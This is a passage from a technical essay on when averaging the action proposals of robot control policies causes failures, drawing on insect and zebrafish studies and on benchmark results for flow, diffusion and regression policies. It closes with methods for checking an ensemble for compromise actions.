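From far away, the targets lie in nearly the same direction, so both sets of neurons can be active and the animal heads between them. As the animal gets closer, the angle between the targets widens until one set suppresses the other, and the animal abruptly turns towards one target. The angle at which this happens depends on ν and on the starting position. Just before the turn, the model becomes very sensitive to differences between the targets, so a slight advantage can decide which one the animal chooses.

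Sridhar and colleagues tested these predictions in virtual reality with fruit flies and locusts, which tend to approach dark vertical objects. Most insects that chose one of two identical black pillars first headed between them, then turned toward one when the pillars appeared about 110° apart to flies or 90° apart to locusts. Both species can distinguish objects less than 10° apart, so they could tell the pillars apart well before they turned. Their early headings pointed between the pillars rather than alternating from one to the other. About 30%, however, went straight to one pillar. With three pillars, the insects typically ruled out one of the outer ones first and then chose between the other two.

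An experiment with young zebrafish shows the grouping step most clearly. Each real fish could follow any of three virtual fish, two swimming 3 centimetres apart and a third 9 centimetres from the nearer of them. The real fish swam either between the close pair or near the third fish, and spent similar amounts of time in each position. It therefore averaged the positions of the close pair and treated them as one target, but didn't favour that target for containing two fish, as a majority rule would have done.

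Averaging at a distance costs little if the choice comes in time. Suppose two targets are 2L apart, and an animal starts at a distance D from the point midway between them, facing it head-on. It walks towards that point until the targets are an angle θ apart, then turns and goes straight to one. Its path has length

D + L tan(θ/4).

With D = 10 metres and L = 3 metres, the direct route to either target is 10.4 metres. Turning at 90° gives a path of 11.2 metres, and turning at 110° gives 11.6 metres. Even an animal that walks to the midpoint before turning covers only 13 metres. The detour gives the animal more time to notice which target is better.

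The deadline for choosing a side is stricter when there is an obstacle. The vehicle in the earlier example starts ten steps from a wide obstacle and needs five steps to one side to clear it. It can drive straight ahead for five steps and still clear the obstacle by using the remaining five to move to one side. A sixth step straight ahead makes a collision unavoidable. The optimal Q therefore has no dip between left and right until the vehicle has no steps to spare.

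This holds only if the vehicle does choose later and keeps to its choice. If its policy averages at every step, the vehicle continues straight after the first step and crashes. As an animal approaches two targets, the angle between them widens, which gives it a natural deadline for choosing. VOTE's threshold works in a similar way only if the predicted actions also move further apart as the obstacle gets closer. If a policy proposes the same two swerves at every distance, their similarity doesn't indicate how much time is left.

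## How often averaging fails in practice

On several standard robot benchmarks, executing the average of a policy's proposals hardly changes the result, even on tasks known for having more than one good solution. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested this with flow policies, which turn random noise into actions. At each decision, their program drew 64 samples for the same observation and executed the mean. They compared this with executing one random sample and with always starting from zero noise, which makes the policy deterministic:

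| Task | One random sample | Zero noise | Mean of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Four jobs in a simulated kitchen (Kitchen) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hanging up a tool (Tool-Hang) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Averaging lowered every score, but by no more than 0.04. Chance could explain differences this small, since detecting a fall from 99% to 97% with 80% probability takes about 760 runs with each rule. If the drop in the kitchen is real, averaging caused only about 2% of runs to fail. Harmless compromise actions may have been more common, because a policy can often correct a poor action at its next decision.

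### One cluster where two seemed likely

Pan and colleagues also plotted the sampled actions in three situations that they chose for their ambiguity. In the first, the T-shaped block was placed so that the robot could go around it equally well to the left or right. The second was the start of the kitchen task, when the robot can begin with any of several jobs. The third was the moment before the tool's insertion, where human demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time. The samples formed a single cluster in each situation, and at the T-shaped block they all went to the same side.

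This conflicts with Chi and colleagues' finding that Diffusion Policy passed the block on the left and right about equally often. Both results could be correct, because the two groups trained different policies and may have examined different block positions. Together, the results show that one can't infer a policy's modes from the task alone.

Regression policies provide a second line of evidence because they learn to output the mean of the demonstrated actions. If demonstrations often gave conflicting actions for the same observation, these policies should do badly. Pan and colleagues compared them with flow policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that require high precision. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned the robot model π0 on the LIBERO tasks. Regression succeeded in 78.0% of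 runs on the hardest set, compared with 81.6% for flow, and in 97.2% on another set, compared with 95.8% for flow. Pan and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons favoured generative policies partly because those policies had better networks.

### Demonstrators that never vary

Tool-Hang was one of the few tasks with a large gap between the two kinds of policy. To find out whether variety in the human demonstrations caused the gap, Pan and colleagues trained a flow policy on them and used it to generate new demonstrations, keeping only the successful runs. They always started the flow policy from zero noise, so it gave the same action for the same observation, and a network trained on its data had no conflicting actions to average.

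| Demonstrations | Flow | Regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Deterministic policy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Flow still performed better, so conflicting demonstrations can't explain the whole gap. Pan and colleagues stress this and call the narrowing slight, but the gap shrank by 60%. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from averaging over varied human demonstrations. Alternatively, a network's behaviour may be easier to imitate by regression than a person's, whether or not the person's actions conflict.

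They also ran a version with smaller networks, in which they deliberately added pauses and noise to the generated demonstrations. Averaged over three network designs, the success rates were:

| Demonstrations | Flow | Regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Deterministic policy | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| With added pauses | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| With added pauses and noise | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

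The pauses make the demonstrations inconsistent, because the demonstrator sometimes waits and sometimes moves in the same situation. They didn't widen the gap, but the average of waiting and moving is just a slow movement in the right direction, which is much less dangerous than the average of a left and a right swerve.

Pan and colleagues attribute flow's remaining advantage to refining actions in several steps, with noise added during training. To support this, they built a deterministic policy with only two steps, the minimal iterative policy (MIP). The first step predicts an action from the observation. The second step, trained to recover demonstrated actions from slightly noisy copies, corrects that prediction. Success rates on Tool-Hang, again averaged over three network designs, were 76% for MIP, 70% for flow and 40% for regression.

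MIP's success shows that a policy doesn't need randomness at run time, but not that a plain average would be safe. Its second step can turn a compromise into a choice. Suppose half the demonstrations steer to −0.6 and half to +0.6. With the noise level that Pan and colleagues used, the ideal second step changes a first prediction a into

0.6 tanh(48.6a).

A prediction of exactly 0 stays at 0, but a small error that makes it 0.05 turns it into 0.59, a clear swerve to the right. Something similar may happen in Pan and colleagues' block task, where flow policies with few steps drove straight into the block and those with more steps went round it. They interpret this as a tendency to stay close to plausible actions, which is compatible with escaping from an average.

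### How varied data can produce a single mode

Sparse data may explain why policies learn one mode for each observation even when demonstrators behave differently. A robot's observation contains many numbers, and a typical dataset has only a few hundred demonstrations, so two demonstrators seldom do different things in nearly the same situation. A network can fit both demonstrations by learning to go left in one situation and right in a slightly different one, without representing both options for either situation.

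The kitchen task supports this explanation. Its 566 demonstrations complete the jobs in many different orders, and Pan and colleagues recorded the orders that trained policies followed over 1,000 runs. The orders varied about as much with deterministic policies as with stochastic ones, so small differences between the runs must have determined the order. Pan and colleagues also measured how strongly the next action responds to a small disturbance. In the kitchen task, the response was about 14 times the size of the disturbance for regression and 12 times for flow, compared with 0.90 and 0.45 times in the block task.

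With more data, more demonstrations would fall close together, which could make it easier for the network to detect where they diverge. Pan and colleagues leave open how often this happens when one policy learns many tasks.

If a policy has only one mode per observation, averaging its samples is safe, but averaging its actions with those of separately trained policies may not be. Suppose one policy passes an obstacle on the left whenever the car is more than 2 cm left of the centre line, and on the right otherwise. Another policy, trained from different starting weights, switches sides 3 cm right of the line. In the 5 cm between these switching points, the policies propose opposite sides, and their average steers into the obstacle. Drawing 64 samples from either policy wouldn't reveal the problem, because each policy proposes only one side at any position.

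### Experiments in which averaging lost

The clearest losses come from rules that average whole plans or predictions made at different times. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) studies world action models, which predict both a robot's actions and the images its cameras will record afterwards. At each decision, the model generates eight candidate plans, and the program averages their predicted futures. Plans whose own futures are closer to that average score higher. The program then either executes the best-scoring plan or averages the actions of all eight, giving more weight to higher-scoring plans.

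They tested one model, Cosmos-Policy, on kitchen tasks and another, LingBot-VA, on two-armed tasks. Success rates were as follows:

| Model | No selection | Weighted average | Best-scoring plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | 66.6% | 64.9% | 67.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 90.2% | 86.4% | 93.0% |

The weighted average did worse than no selection. For Cosmos-Policy, with 1,200 runs per method, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. For LingBot-VA, with about 500 runs per method, the 6.6-point gap between averaging and selecting is more than three standard errors if the runs are independent.

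Ruan and colleagues give two reasons for the loss. The plans may represent different movements, such as approaching an object from different directions, so their average fits none of them. The actions also include rotations, which a simple numerical average can distort. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. If the loss remained after averaging the rotations properly, distorted rotations could not be the main cause.

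Temporal ensembling has a mixed record too. The developers of π0 found early on that it hurt performance, so they executed chunks without averaging them. Zhan and colleagues saw a similar loss with π0.5. However, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* found no such loss with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO. On three sets of tasks, averaging succeeded in 98.0%, 98.5% and 98.8% of runs, compared with 97.8%, 97.5% and 99.2% for executing whole chunks. The chunks in that test were ten actions long, whereas Zhan and colleagues' were 50. Longer chunks allow much older predictions into the average, which may explain part of the difference.

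The same paper provides a more informative comparison using its own diffusion policies. At every step, there were ten overlapping predictions for the current action. One rule averaged them with equal weights and another picked one at random, so the two rules differed only in how they used the same predictions.

| Tasks | Whole chunks | Mean of ten predictions | One of ten at random |
|---|---|---|---|
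| LIBERO, 90 tasks | 89.2% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| LIBERO, ten long tasks | 88.7% | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Can | 97.2% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Square | 85.4% | 80.6% | 82.4% |
| Transport | 12.6% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| Tool-Hang | 75.2% | 42.2% | 71.8% |

Averaging performed about as well as random selection on most tasks but almost 30 points worse on Tool-Hang. Yet across Can, Square, Transport and Tool-Hang, the averaged predictions were closer to held-out human actions than the policy's ordinary chunks were, as the error-minus-spread identity predicts. A lower average prediction error therefore doesn't guarantee better control.

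The demonstrations for these four tasks came from one experienced operator. In a further test with demonstrations from several people of mixed skill, the gap between random selection and averaging grew from 1.8 to 7.3 points on Square but stayed below one point on Can and Transport. More varied demonstrations may have produced more conflicts on Square, but they may also have made the predictions less accurate in other ways.

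### Averages of separately trained policies

The study trained several separate policies on the same demonstrations, starting from different random weights, and grouped them in fives. It then either averaged each group's actions or picked a member at random. All policies in this comparison executed ten actions from each chunk.

| Task | Single policy | Mean of five | One of five at random |
|---|---|---|---|
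| Can | 97.2% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| Square | 85.4% | 88.3% | 87.1% |
| Transport | 12.6% | 41.5% | 22.8% |
| Tool-Hang | 75.2% | 74.9% | 86.7% |

On Transport, a long task that requires two arms to coordinate, averaging more than tripled the success rate and did much better than random selection. This is strong evidence that the policies' errors were partly independent and cancelled out. On Tool-Hang, the average was no better than a single policy, while random selection gained more than 11 points.

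Random selection also beat the single policy on all four tasks. Randomly choosing one member for the whole run would only have matched the members' average success rate, so the gain must come from switching between them. If one member gets stuck repeating a mistake, another may get the robot moving again. In the dithering problem, by contrast, switching interrupts a plan that would have worked.

*Swarm Behavior Cloning* (2024) also averages policies trained separately on the same demonstrations. It reports that their actions differ most in states that the training data cover poorly, and that large differences can make the average a poor action. Its method trains the policies to process each state more similarly, which reduced their disagreement and improved performance across eight environments. This could prevent a split between modes if it led all the policies to choose the same one. But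 disagreement in a poorly covered state may mean that none of the policies has learned a good action there, so the result doesn't show how many of the bad averages lay between good actions.

*Comparing Action Aggregation Strategies in Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action* (Oliveira and Caarls, 2020) tested aggregation rules on two balancing tasks and a simulated running robot. The data-centre rule, which repeatedly drops the proposal farthest from the mean, worked well when the combined action controlled the machine during training. Policies that are trained separately and combined later can't adapt to one another in this way, because they don't learn from the results of the combined action.

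None of these experiments starts with policies known to pass an obstacle on different sides. A direct test would train many policies separately, record which side each one takes, and build some groups from one side and others from both. If averaging worked in the one-sided groups but caused collisions in the mixed ones, the collisions could be attributed to combining policies that take different sides.

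### Which explanations fit the results

Averaging separately trained policies helped greatly on Transport, while the largest loss came from averaging a single policy's predictions on Tool-Hang. These results don't fit the idea that averaging is safe within one policy and dangerous across separate ones. But the separate policies shared their training data, which probably made them more likely to choose the same side. Policies that learn by trial and error can diverge more, because each one's early successes affect what it tries next.

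The absence of real forks, where a task has more than one distinct good option, better explains the cases where averaging works. If there is only one good way to pick up a can, averaging should work, as it did in Duell and Udluft's tests. Averaging readily failed when researchers built a fork into the task, as in the navigation tests of ZipDrift and MARS. Shared control also produced more collisions when a person and an autopilot could have different plans.

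The block and kitchen tasks offer several solutions, so they need another explanation. The policies for these tasks seem to have learned one action for each observation, even though the demonstrations varied, so the samples that the program averages don't split between different solutions.

Results on Tool-Hang point to another cause that has little to do with choosing between routes. Pan and colleagues averaged 64 samples for the same observation and lost only four points. Averaging predictions from ten different moments did almost 30 points worse than picking one of them. The experiments used different networks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the main problem was mixing predictions from different times.

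This could happen when demonstrations contain pauses. In a drawer-opening task, human demonstrators stopped for several steps at the handle before pulling, perhaps to check their grip. If a policy's only input is the current image, it has no information about how long the pause has lasted, so some overlapping predictions may be to wait and others to move. Their average would make the robot move slowly and too early. On a task that tolerates little error, this could be enough to cause a failure, although nobody has shown that it caused the loss on Tool-Hang. Median ensembling would remove isolated bad predictions, but it wouldn't determine how long the robot should wait.

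### Checking a particular system

Since benchmark results don't transfer reliably from one task to another, a designer should check the ensemble on its own task. The program first needs to save every proposal, the executed average and the observation at each decision. Two numbers then help to find suspicious decisions:

- S, the root-mean-square distance of the proposals from their mean, measures how much they disagree.
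- D, the distance from the mean to the nearest proposal, measures how far the executed action is from anything that a policy proposed.

For the larger steering group, S is 0.59 and D is 0.43, so the average lies far from every proposal. For its three left members, S is 0.04, and D is 0 because the average coincides with one of their proposals. With only two proposals, D always equals S, even when the proposals are almost identical.

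The comparison becomes less useful for long chunks. A chunk of 16 actions with seven components each contains 112 numbers. If 64 such chunks come from a single round Gaussian cluster, the nearest one will typically be more than 0.8 times S from the mean, so a large D doesn't prove there are two modes. Plotting the proposals along the direction in which they differ most helps. Two groups with a gap between them suggest a fork, while one continuous spread suggests ordinary error.

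The next step is to plot S against the robot's position or the stage of the task. A peak in front of an obstacle probably has a different cause from one in an unfamiliar part of the room, and the distance from each observation to the nearest training example helps to tell them apart. High disagreement close to many training examples suggests that there are conflicting good actions, while far from all of them it suggests that the policies are extrapolating. For overlapping chunks, the plot should also show the age of each prediction, since a split between old and new predictions may only mean that the robot has moved to another part of the task.

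The designer needs to compare values as well as measure disagreement, because policies can disagree and still have a good average. Pan and colleagues estimated Q for each sampled action by executing it in simulation, having the policy finish the task from there many times, and averaging the rewards. The same method works for the mean. The program tries the mean and each proposal from the same saved state, and the mean is a compromise action if its value is lower than every proposal's.

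Random variation can hide a case where the mean action is worse than every proposal. The lowest of 64 noisy estimates will usually be too low, which makes the mean look better by comparison. To avoid this, the program can use one set of runs to identify the worst proposal and a fresh set to compare it with the mean.

Averaging can be safe for one step and still fail when repeated. The vehicle that starts ten steps from an obstacle can safely drive straight for one step, but not for all ten. The designer should therefore compare averaging once and then following one policy with averaging at every step. If only the second version fails, the choice between policies can be postponed, but continued averaging postpones it indefinitely.

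Ruan and colleagues could not use this kind of replay on LingBot-VA's tasks because the simulator has no function for saving its state. On a real robot, the designer can instead check whether the averaged path crosses an obstacle that the proposed paths avoid. A learned critic can also score the averaged action, but its estimate may be poor for an action that no policy has tried.

Starting these tests from the decisions where the policies disagree most saves a lot of time. If a fork occurs in only 2% of ordinary runs, a designer would need about 50 runs to see one, and hundreds more to measure how often averaging fails there.
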